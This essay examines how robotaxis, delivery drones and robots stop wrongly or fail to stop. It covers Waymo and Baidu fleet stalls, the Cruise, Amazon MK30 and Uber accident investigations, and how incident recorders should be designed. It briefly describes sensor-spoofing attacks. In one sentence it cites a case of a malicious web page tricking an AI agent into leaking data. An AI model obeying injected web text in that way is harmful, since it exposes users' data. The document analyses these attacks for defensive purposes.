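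Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete, because the confirmation requests that triggered the event were also part of the problem. Waymo had introduced them as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and had not adjusted them as the fleet grew. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can now also mark an area as having a blackout, which reduces requests. This should prevent some false stops by making the cars less likely to wait, but it also removes a human check from some dangerous junctions.

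On the evening of 31 March 2026, many robotaxis in Wuhan appear to have stopped at nearly the same time. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads. A traffic officer said at least 100 were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries.

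The most likely cause of the Wuhan outage is a lost connection. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, argued this in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* because so many cars had stopped at once. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, states more firmly that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped them where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. Neither account is an official finding. When FintecDaily (2026) reported in September that the service had restarted in some outer districts, Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes.

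If the commentary is correct, the cars did what their designers intended, but the design was bad for a fleet. One car that stops when it loses its connection is a nuisance, but a hundred stopped on main roads can block the routes that police and recovery crews would use to reach them. The final draft of a compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require an automated driving system to use its onboard systems to handle poor communications or a failure of remote assistance.

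The harm from a false stop therefore depends on what the other cars are doing. If the streets are already so jammed that another stopped car does 20 units of harm instead of 1, against 1,000 for a missed stop, the probability of needing to stop that justifies stopping rises from about 0.1% to about 2%. A car can adjust its threshold only if it detects the jam or the operator's computers supply the information. If it loses its connection, it has to rely on its own sensors.

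### Missed stops and repeated recalls

The best public evidence on missed stops comes from recalls, in which a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and describes the remedy. For robotaxis, the remedy is often a software update.

Waymo recalled its fifth-generation driving system in June 2026 because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported one such case in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five on 19 April, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better recognition of cones would not solve the second problem, because the car may have detected the closure and still driven into it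 to avoid another hazard.

*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall entry, records that Waymo began to update the software on 16 June. Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones a few days later.

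California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Besides the construction zones, the department cited a car that had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. It had no permanent remedy yet, so it had temporarily limited its cars to roads without this problem.

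On the same day, Waymo filed a recall concerning traffic directed by hand by police officers and other emergency workers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind it, in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The defect was that cars might not stay stopped. This resembles an unlatched trigger, although the published account does not describe the software in enough detail to confirm this. Waymo had finished the update for this defect on 6 November, before filing the recall.

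NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar error in an earlier recall, in which cars stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's remedy had worked, because most of the reported violations came after the company said it was in place. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. A test that checks only whether the monitor detected the hazard would pass a car with either defect.

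The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record mentions a report that gives 3,871, but someone probably copied that figure from the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation, because the same number appears in the letter about that recall from NHTSA (2026). The difference of 617 is not necessarily the number of sixth-generation cars, because Waymo may also have added or retired older ones between the recalls.

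Neither number is a good denominator for the missed stops, because the rate at which cars fail to avoid closed lanes depends on how many closed lanes they encountered. Without that count, eight incidents in 37 days could be a very low rate or an alarming one. The dates are more informative, because the incidents came in clusters of five, seven and three. Human drivers misread cones too, but robotaxis share the same software, so a layout of cones that confuses one may well confuse the next until the operator closes the route.

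### Stops that people provoke

In 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. Each car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. The activists needed no knowledge of the software except that the cars stop for things it cannot interpret.

The cars arguably behaved correctly. An unexplained object on the bonnet could be debris from a collision or could be covering a sensor, and driving off with it might injure someone. But a trigger that works as designed can still let any passer-by halt the machine. Security researchers have shown that this is possible without touching the vehicle. They projected pictures of people onto roads and sent laser pulses into lidar sensors, and driving systems braked for pedestrians and obstacles that did not exist. These experiments show that the attacks can work under the conditions tested, but not how often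 anyone tries them on public roads.

A more sensitive trigger makes it harder for an attacker to cause a missed stop but easier to provoke a false one. Suppose an attacker can fool a car's camera but not its radar. If the car stops when either sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker cannot hide a real obstacle that the radar detects, but can halt the car by making the camera detect a false one. If the car stops only when both sensors detect an obstacle, a false one in the camera image has no effect, but hiding a real one from the camera causes a missed stop. Whether a false stop or a missed stop is worse depends on where the car is.

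The average harm of a false stop is a reasonable figure to use when false stops happen at random, but an attacker who provokes a stop can choose when and where it happens, for example on a level crossing or at the entrance to a fire station. Designers therefore need to consider the worst place an attacker could force the car to stop.

A car is harder to fool if it compares different kinds of sensor and checks whether an object persists and moves as a solid thing would. These checks take time, so they work better for distant objects than for ones just in front of the bumper. The car can also make its response less useful to an attacker by slowing down while it checks and, if it has to stop, creeping out of the lane once its sensors confirm that the way is clear. A remote assistant can look at the picture and release the car, unless there is a cone on the bonnet, which a person has to remove.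 Attackers who provoke many stops at once could also overload the assistants, as the power cut did.

### What operators disclose and what leaves no trace

The public knows about the 1,593 stops because Waymo chose to disclose the number. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company would not give regulators such details in public at a conference on 9 January. It disclosed the total three weeks later but still said that similar data in its quarterly reports was confidential. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many vehicles it had for each remote operator. The city cannot see the detailed reports that Waymo files with the commission, so it cannot check whether the longest stops happened near hospitals or fire stations.

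Crash statistics do not show what individual stops cause or prevent. At the hearing, a Waymo representative said that its cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late because of a stopped car does not count as a crash, so crash data alone makes a cautious fleet look better than it is. Data on stops alone makes it look worse, because nobody records the crash that a car avoided by waiting at a dark junction while another driver sped through.

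The commission counts any stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, whether its software could not handle the situation or someone put a cone on its bonnet. Waymo adds that it cannot always tell whether the help was necessary unless an expert reviews the event. Reviewing every stop would be expensive, but a sample would be enough for many purposes. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of 200 of the 1,593 stops and estimate the share that were unnecessary to within about seven percentage points.

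Studying missed stops requires a different sample, because they may leave no record. For closed freeway lanes, analysts could compare road agencies' closure schedules with the cars' routes. This would show how many closures the cars handled correctly for each one they drove into, and might reveal unreported incidents.

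## Accident investigations in which the stop itself went wrong

Fleet data can show how often machines stop badly, but it usually takes an investigation to explain a single bad stop. Investigators have reconstructed accidents in which a robotaxi drove on with a woman underneath it, two delivery drones switched off their motors in mid-air, and a test car delayed braking for a second as it approached a pedestrian. In each case the machine followed a rule its designers had written to keep people safe.

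### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street against the pedestrian signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car in the next lane. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. It ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her.

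In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the accident. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's report, including parts of the collision-detection logic. Stanford CIS (2024) criticised these redactions and noted Exponent's reputation for working with defendants. Outsiders can follow the sequence of events but cannot check every step of the reasoning.

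The times below run from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. The Cruise car is tracking both of them, but its software does not consider that they might collide |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
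| +1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| +1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The first impact was probably unavoidable. Exponent calculated that to avoid it, the car would have had to request braking at the moment she landed. Braking in the next half-second could have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not work out by how much. It judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

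The car drove on because its software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. If it had identified a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but its response to a side impact was an "outermost lane stop", a minimal risk manoeuvre that takes the car out of traffic. The software located the impact using tracking data from just before contact, when the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg. The leg was sticking out towards the next lane, so the data put her beside the car instead of in front of it.

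Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

Exponent rejects the explanation that the car dragged her in its second movement because it failed to recognise a person. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a correct label would not have changed the response. The software needed her correct position, so a better pedestrian classifier would probably not have fixed the problem.

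A monitor for wheel problems eventually stopped the car. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because the cars' programming let them drive up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

Pulling over is normally sensible, but it reduces the risk only if nobody is under the car. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 driving systems for a software update that it said would have kept the car still in this accident. A car that stays still after more kinds of collision will also block more lanes, and San Francisco's fire crews had already complained for months about robotaxis that stopped in the road and stayed there.

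Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and wrote that it could not assign a single root cause to the accident as a whole. It named the mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement, and the wrong position and the map error as contributing factors.

### How the dragging dropped out of Cruise's reports

Cruise had good evidence of the dragging within hours. A contractor took more than 100 photos and videos at the scene, some showing a trail of blood. At 3:45 am Matthew Wood, director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved again after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 am, but nobody received a notification until 6:28 am. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met any regulators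 that day.

Cruise planned to play the video in those meetings and wait for questions. In the meeting with NHTSA, Wood's internet connection kept failing. He also paused the video after the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although a company lawyer had called it the "biggest issue" while preparing for the meeting.

Cruise next met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the two still disagree about which video Cruise played. Two Cruise employees recalled Wood telling the officials that the car went to a "minimal risk condition". The term was technically correct but did not indicate that a person was under the car. Cruise used it again on 19 October in a written answer to the California Public Utilities Commission. The answer described the pullover but not the dragging, although the attached video showed both.

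The video played without interruption that afternoon for the city's transport, police and fire officials, and it was clear enough that they noticed the movement and asked whether the woman was underneath. NHTSA also received a full copy that day, but Cruise's written report left out the dragging.

NHTSA's rules required a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had given this job to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. In the second report, on 10 October, the paralegal wrote that there were no updates, and Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone else had reviewed it. Cruise first described the car "pulling the individual forward" in its third report, on 3 November, after General Motors had urged it to. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not disclosed the movement.

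Three authorities penalized Cruise for its incomplete accounts. The utilities commission fined it $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal's *GM's Self-Driving Cruise Unit To Pay $112K for Delaying Crash Report* (2024). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty through a consent order, which also records that Cruise had amended four other crash reports to add missing details about what its driving system did. Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

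The omission is undisputed, but it is less clear whether anyone meant to deceive. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In the later agreement with prosecutors, Cruise accepted responsibility for submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. However, a company may accept such a settlement for many reasons, and the admission does not identify who intended what.

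### Amazon, Pendleton, December 2024

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off, flies and lands without a pilot. On 16 December 2024, during tests in Pendleton, Oregon, one dropped a package at a mock house, climbed to 217 feet (66 metres), then cut the power to all six propellers and fell to the ground. Four minutes later a second MK30 also cut its power and fell, from 183 feet (56 metres) above a taxiway. Nobody was hurt in either crash. These details come from DroneXL (2025), which relied on Bloomberg's review of documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

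DroneDJ (2025) describes the sequence that led to the shutdown:

1. A software change made the drones' lidar, which measures height, more sensitive.
2. In the rain, the lidar falsely indicated that the drones were on the ground.
3. The flight software registered a landing.
4. It shut down the motors, as it would after any landing.

Stopping the propellers protects anyone near a drone that has landed, but in the air it takes away the drone's only means of staying up. Ignoring air resistance, a drone falls 217 feet in about 3.7 seconds, which leaves little time to detect the mistake and restart the motors.

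Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that were pushed in when it touched down. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg article, cites an unnamed source who said that the older drone confirmed a landing when two of its three sensors agreed. Under that rule, two working switches would have overridden the lidar's false landing reading in the rain. A single jammed switch also could not have kept the propellers turning after a landing.

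Amazon's engineers removed the switches from the MK30. Slashdot reports that the company said it had found ways to replicate them, but the replacements did not prevent two false landings in one day.

The copy of the NTSB record on RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the official cause in one sentence, which attributes the loss of power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". It omits the rain, the missing switches and the rule that cut the motors. The record also lists the weather as "VMC", the aviation code for conditions good enough to fly by sight, so an analyst searching the database for bad-weather accidents would probably miss this one.

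A similar accident had happened five years earlier, in June 2019, when an experimental Aurora aircraft with eight lift motors began to vibrate during an automatic landing. According to the NTSB, the vibration was stronger than in the measurements used to set the autopilot's threshold for detecting the ground. The autopilot switched to its ground mode and slowed the rotors while the aircraft was still in the air. A database might list one accident under "vibration" and the other under "software", although the dangerous step was the same in both.

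### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

The oldest of the three cases is also the one with the most detailed public timeline. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

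| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes back and forth between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the path. It is too late to steer round her, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
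| 0.2 | The suppression ends. An alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions. It then treated her as a newly detected object, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

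Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second suppression because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up very abruptly. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The concern about false alarms had some basis, as another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. However, rear-end crashes can also happen without unnecessary braking.

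The software's response after the suppression is harder to defend. If it calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. It therefore braked less in these cases than when it calculated that it could still avoid a crash. The NTSB found that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber later changed it.

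Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph when the pause began. If it had started braking at once but kept to Uber's limit on how quickly the braking could build up, it would still have reached her at more than 30 mph. If it had braked as hard as the road surface allowed after a 0.3-second delay, it would have reached her at about 20 mph.

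Earlier recognition would have made a much bigger difference. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away. Slowing at a moderate rate of 3 metres per second every second, it could have stopped in about 67 metres. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The trade-off between false and missed stops was so severe at 1.2 seconds only because the software had not recognised the hazard sooner.

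The human fallback failed too. While the car was moving, the operator had spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But she would have had to notice the woman without help, because no alert sounded when the suppression began. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Exponent's Cruise report gives two to three seconds as a typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night.

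Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's driving system was active. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them, often because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

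The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against inattention, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The braking rule appears in the findings but not in the statement of probable cause.

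### A safe response to the wrong situation

The three responses would each have been reasonable in a different situation:

| Accident | What the software registered | What was happening | Response | When it would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | A side impact | A woman was under the car | Pull out of traffic | After a minor collision, with nobody under the car |
| Amazon | A landing | The drones were high in the air | Cut the motors | On the ground |
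| Uber | A hazard that might be a false alarm | A woman was in the car's path | Hold back the brakes for a second | If the hazard had not been real |

Recording a one-word cause for each accident would hide this pattern. A clerk could reasonably enter "perception" for Cruise, "software" for Amazon and "human error" for Uber, and anyone reading the resulting statistics would see three unrelated problems. Each label could also lead to an incomplete fix. Uber could have hired a more attentive operator without changing the braking rule, and Amazon could have reversed its update while still relying on a landing check that the next change might break.

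The accidents also suggest that a machine should check that the conditions for a fallback hold before carrying it out. In every case, other evidence could have shown that the response was wrong: the legs in Cruise's side camera, the squat switches on Amazon's older drone, and the Volvo's own braking system. Such checks matter most when the response is hard to reverse. A drone that wrongly keeps its propellers turning can stop them a moment later, but if it cuts them in flight, it may not have time to recover.

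The comparison of harms used for triggers also applies to the choice of fallback. If dragging somebody does 1,000 times as much harm as needlessly blocking a lane, a car that has just hit something should move only if the chance that a person is underneath is below about 0.1%. It would be hard to justify that much confidence from a few intermittent lidar readings.

### Mechanism and frequency

People outside Cruise needed the car's data to learn that the location of the impact mattered more than how the car classified the pedestrian. Such a finding can justify action after one event, because every car with the same software and map has the same weakness.

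The day after the accident, Cruise engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer initially decided that the data did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case".

Cruise described the accident as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, but one event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate between about one in 0.9 million miles and one in 200 million. Miles are also the wrong unit for judging the decision to pull over. An analyst would need to know how many times a Cruise car had hit something, how it responded each time, and how often that response was wrong. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that figure is of little use without a count of how often people crossed in front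 of the cars.

Investigators also choose which accidents to examine. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the agency declined to investigate a later Amazon drone incident. The article also says that Amazon had paused deliveries for a time because dust might interfere with the drones' altitude sensors, a problem it discovered in the Arizona desert. A list of investigated crashes would omit a weakness that a company found and fixed before anything fell, as well as the many times a car pulled over after a minor collision and nobody was hurt.

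Regulators can collect some of the missing counts. In its settlement offer to the California Public Utilities Commission, Cruise promised monthly reports on cars that entered a minimal risk condition, obstructed traffic and needed staff to retrieve them. Those reports would help measure how often stopped cars block the road, but they would leave out a car that dragged somebody while pulling over and ended up clear of traffic.

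## What the machine itself must record

Exponent could explain the Cruise accident because the car had saved its lidar readings and camera images. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine an accident without such data. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, a forklift's AI fails to recognise the person, and the emergency brake doesn't engage. Without a record of the failure, neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

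### From the sensor to the stored file

A recorder usually writes to a rolling buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which each new entry replaces the oldest. When a trigger fires, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent storage and adds the data from a set time afterwards. The file therefore covers the moments before the event, even though nobody predicted it.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for one. The recorder overwrites its oldest entries when its memory is full, and the draft does not describe any way to freeze the entries after an accident. Without one, a robot that keeps running will eventually erase the evidence.

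The buffer has to reach back to the start of the problem. Uber's radar detected the woman in Tempe 5.6 seconds before the impact, so a five-second buffer would have lost the first wrong classification. Some problems develop over hours. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional case in which a care robot fails to raise the alarm after an elderly woman falls. Its records for the previous 24 hours show that it kept losing its connection to the sensors in her home and that its own sensor data was wrong. A cleaner's statement that she wiped the robot with disinfectant every week probably explains the bad data. A designer can cover both kinds of problem with a short buffer for pictures and a long one for small readings, such as battery level and connection status.

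People should be able to start a recording as well, for example by pressing a button on the robot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were digital services, but a robot's monitors can miss incidents too.

The camera, the lidar and the brake controller may each have their own clock. If the camera's clock is 0.3 seconds fast, the log may show the robot braking before it took the picture that made it brake. Designers can synchronise the clocks over the robot's internal network and record any remaining difference. The ethical black box logs the robot's time alongside its own for this reason. Keeping the entries in the order they arrived also helps. In an example in the draft, a "Run" command is stamped with the time of a "Halt" command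 given more than ten seconds earlier, presumably because of a typing error. The mistake is obvious only because the entries around it are in sequence.

A checksum, a short number computed from the contents of an entry, reveals accidental damage. The draft uses a non-cryptographic checksum, so somebody who edits an entry can compute a new one. A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge if the signing key is in protected hardware. Including a digital fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one also exposes deletions. An operator who controls the key could still rewrite the whole log, so the robot should regularly send a fingerprint to an independent party.

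A collision can cut the power before the recorder has finished saving its data, so the recorder needs its own small battery or capacitor. A camera that takes ten full-HD pictures a second produces about 62 megabytes of uncompressed data a second, or 1.9 gigabytes in half a minute. A drive that writes 500 megabytes a second needs almost four seconds to store that. Data should flow only from the robot to the recorder, as the draft requires, so that a broken recorder cannot interfere with the brakes.

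Once the recorder has saved a file, the software should protect it from deletion until somebody has reviewed it. A fixed retention period can start after the review.

### A record of one stop

Suppose a warehouse robot is travelling at 2 metres a second towards a pallet that somebody has left in the aisle. A printed sheet hangs over the pallet, and its dense pattern is unlike anything in the robot's training pictures. The vision model labels the area as empty floor, but a monitor for unfamiliar images stops the robot. The table sets out what the record of such a stop should contain, with invented values for this one:

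| Field | What to record | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time | First abnormal reading, trigger, start of braking and standstill, with the clock error | 10:42:07.0, 07.2, 07.3 and 09.3, accurate to 0.01 seconds |
| Software and model version | Version numbers and fingerprints of the installed files | Software 4.2, vision model 17, both matching the release |
| Operating-domain status | Whether the robot was within each of its limits | Within its limits for place, speed, load and lighting |
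| Monitor that fired | Its name, and the state of the other monitors | Unfamiliar-image monitor. Lidar stop not triggered, because the pallet was beyond its 3-metre limit |
| Score and threshold | The scores that led to the stop, and the threshold at the time | 0.91, 0.93 and 0.92, against a threshold of 0.80 |
| Raw inputs | Sensor data from before and after, and the picture as the model received it | 30 seconds on each side. Lidar detected a flat surface 6 metres ahead at the first abnormal picture |
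| Fallback and rejected alternatives | The chosen manoeuvre, and why the software ruled out others | Straight stop. Steering round rejected because a worker was beside the aisle |
| Time to reach the safe state | Time from trigger to standstill, and the deadline | 2.1 seconds, against a deadline of 3 |
| Human actions | Who did what, including any change to the scene | A worker took down the sheet at 10:43. A supervisor kept it |
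| Restart authority | Who allowed the restart, on what evidence and with what limits | The supervisor, at 11:05, after a camera test. Limited to 0.5 metres a second until an engineer reviews the stop |

Engineers can check these entries against one another. The robot covered 0.6 metres before it began to brake and 2 metres while braking, so it should have stopped 3.4 metres from the pallet. If the lidar shows a smaller gap, the brakes may be worn or one of the clocks may be wrong. The record should include the measured wheel speed as well as the braking command because the same command can have different physical consequences depending on the machine's state, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out.

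The lidar entry also lets investigators estimate what would have happened without the learned monitor. The lidar would have triggered a stop 3 metres from the pallet, and the robot would have needed 2.2 metres to stop, assuming the same brakes and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The learned monitor therefore gave extra warning but probably did not prevent a collision.

A list of rejected alternatives could have shown directly that the car in the Cruise accident ruled out staying put because it had registered a side impact. However, many learned controllers produce a single movement without comparing options. For these controllers, the field should state that the software compared no alternatives, and nobody should add a plausible reason afterwards.

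The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stop if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. When a machine restarts this way, the record should identify the rule that allowed the restart and the readings that satisfied it.

The robot cannot record everything that matters. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also preserving the organisational context, such as design changes after deployment, known risks and approvals. Here, investigators would want to know who set the threshold at 0.80 and whether anyone had recently changed it. The record has no field for the cause because an analyst must assign it later.

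### Evidence of an attack

The camera may have been faulty, the sheet may have been a supplier's new packaging, or somebody may have designed the pattern to hide the pallet. A summary such as "unfamiliar image, controlled stop, restarted 11:05" would fit all three explanations. The ethical black box draft includes an example entry with the same weakness, which lists "obstacle detected" as the reason for a turn. A robot with a dirty sensor could log the same words when nothing was there.

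Raw pictures can help rule out a camera fault. A dead pixel stays in the same place in every picture, while a printed pattern grows as the robot approaches. Compression can destroy some of this evidence. The ethical black box stores camera pictures as JPEG files, which lose fine detail that may have misled the model.

The other sensors can show which reading was wrong. The lidar detected a flat surface where the vision model labelled empty floor, so the error was probably in the camera or the model. The comparison does not show whether someone designed the pattern to cause the error.

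Engineers can learn more by reproducing the failure:

1. Run the same version of the model on the saved pictures. If the error does not recur, look for a fault in timing, memory or the processor.
2. Hang the sheet over the pallet again and test the robot from several distances and angles.
3. Replace the sheet with a blank one, then with a scrambled version of the pattern in the same colours.
4. Repeat the tests with other packaging.

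If the original pattern hides the pallet but the scrambled versions do not, the exact arrangement matters, as one would expect of a crafted pattern. If many kinds of packaging hide the pallet, the model probably has a general weakness.

The supervisor should keep the sheet because it may be the best evidence. Five hundred identical sheets in a packaging company's delivery suggest an innocent explanation, but a single sheet that matches no supplier's packaging and that somebody taped up at camera height is more suspicious. Door and network logs can show who entered the aisle and whether anyone copied the model or repeatedly tested pictures on it.

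Comparing the installed model's fingerprint with the official release's can reveal whether somebody altered the model after its release. A match does not rule out an earlier attack, because if somebody had poisoned the training data, the official release would have the same weakness.

If attacks are rare, it takes several pieces of evidence to make one likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 stops in front of strange patterns involves an attack, and that the result with the scrambled sheets is 50 times as likely after an attack as after an innocent event. That result raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to only about 5%, so a successful reproduction alone is not enough. If the sheet also matches no supplier's packaging, and this is independently 20 times as likely after an attack, the probability rises to about 50%.

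No sensor can show that the pattern was deliberate, either, since somebody might have hung up an art poster without thinking about robots. Even if investigators find the person who designed the pattern, the model still has a weakness that can make the robot unsafe, and its developers should fix it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes a similar point about software agents. When a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking data, both the page and the agent's poor filtering of its inputs are causal factors.

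### Recorders for cars and robots

Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds, according to Winfield and colleagues. UN Regulation No. 160, which covers event data recorders in cars, requires only five seconds of speed data from before a crash. A sudden change in speed or the firing of an airbag triggers the recorder, so a car that stops without hitting anything may leave no record. Most of the crash measurements end within a fraction of a second of the impact. Such a recorder would probably have missed most of the Cruise dragging, which began almost two seconds after the car touched the woman.

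UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a separate data storage system for automated driving. It records the time and the software version whenever the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. This helps establish whether the person or the system was driving. The regulation does not require camera pictures or monitor scores, so an investigator could learn that the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre but not be able to judge whether it should have.

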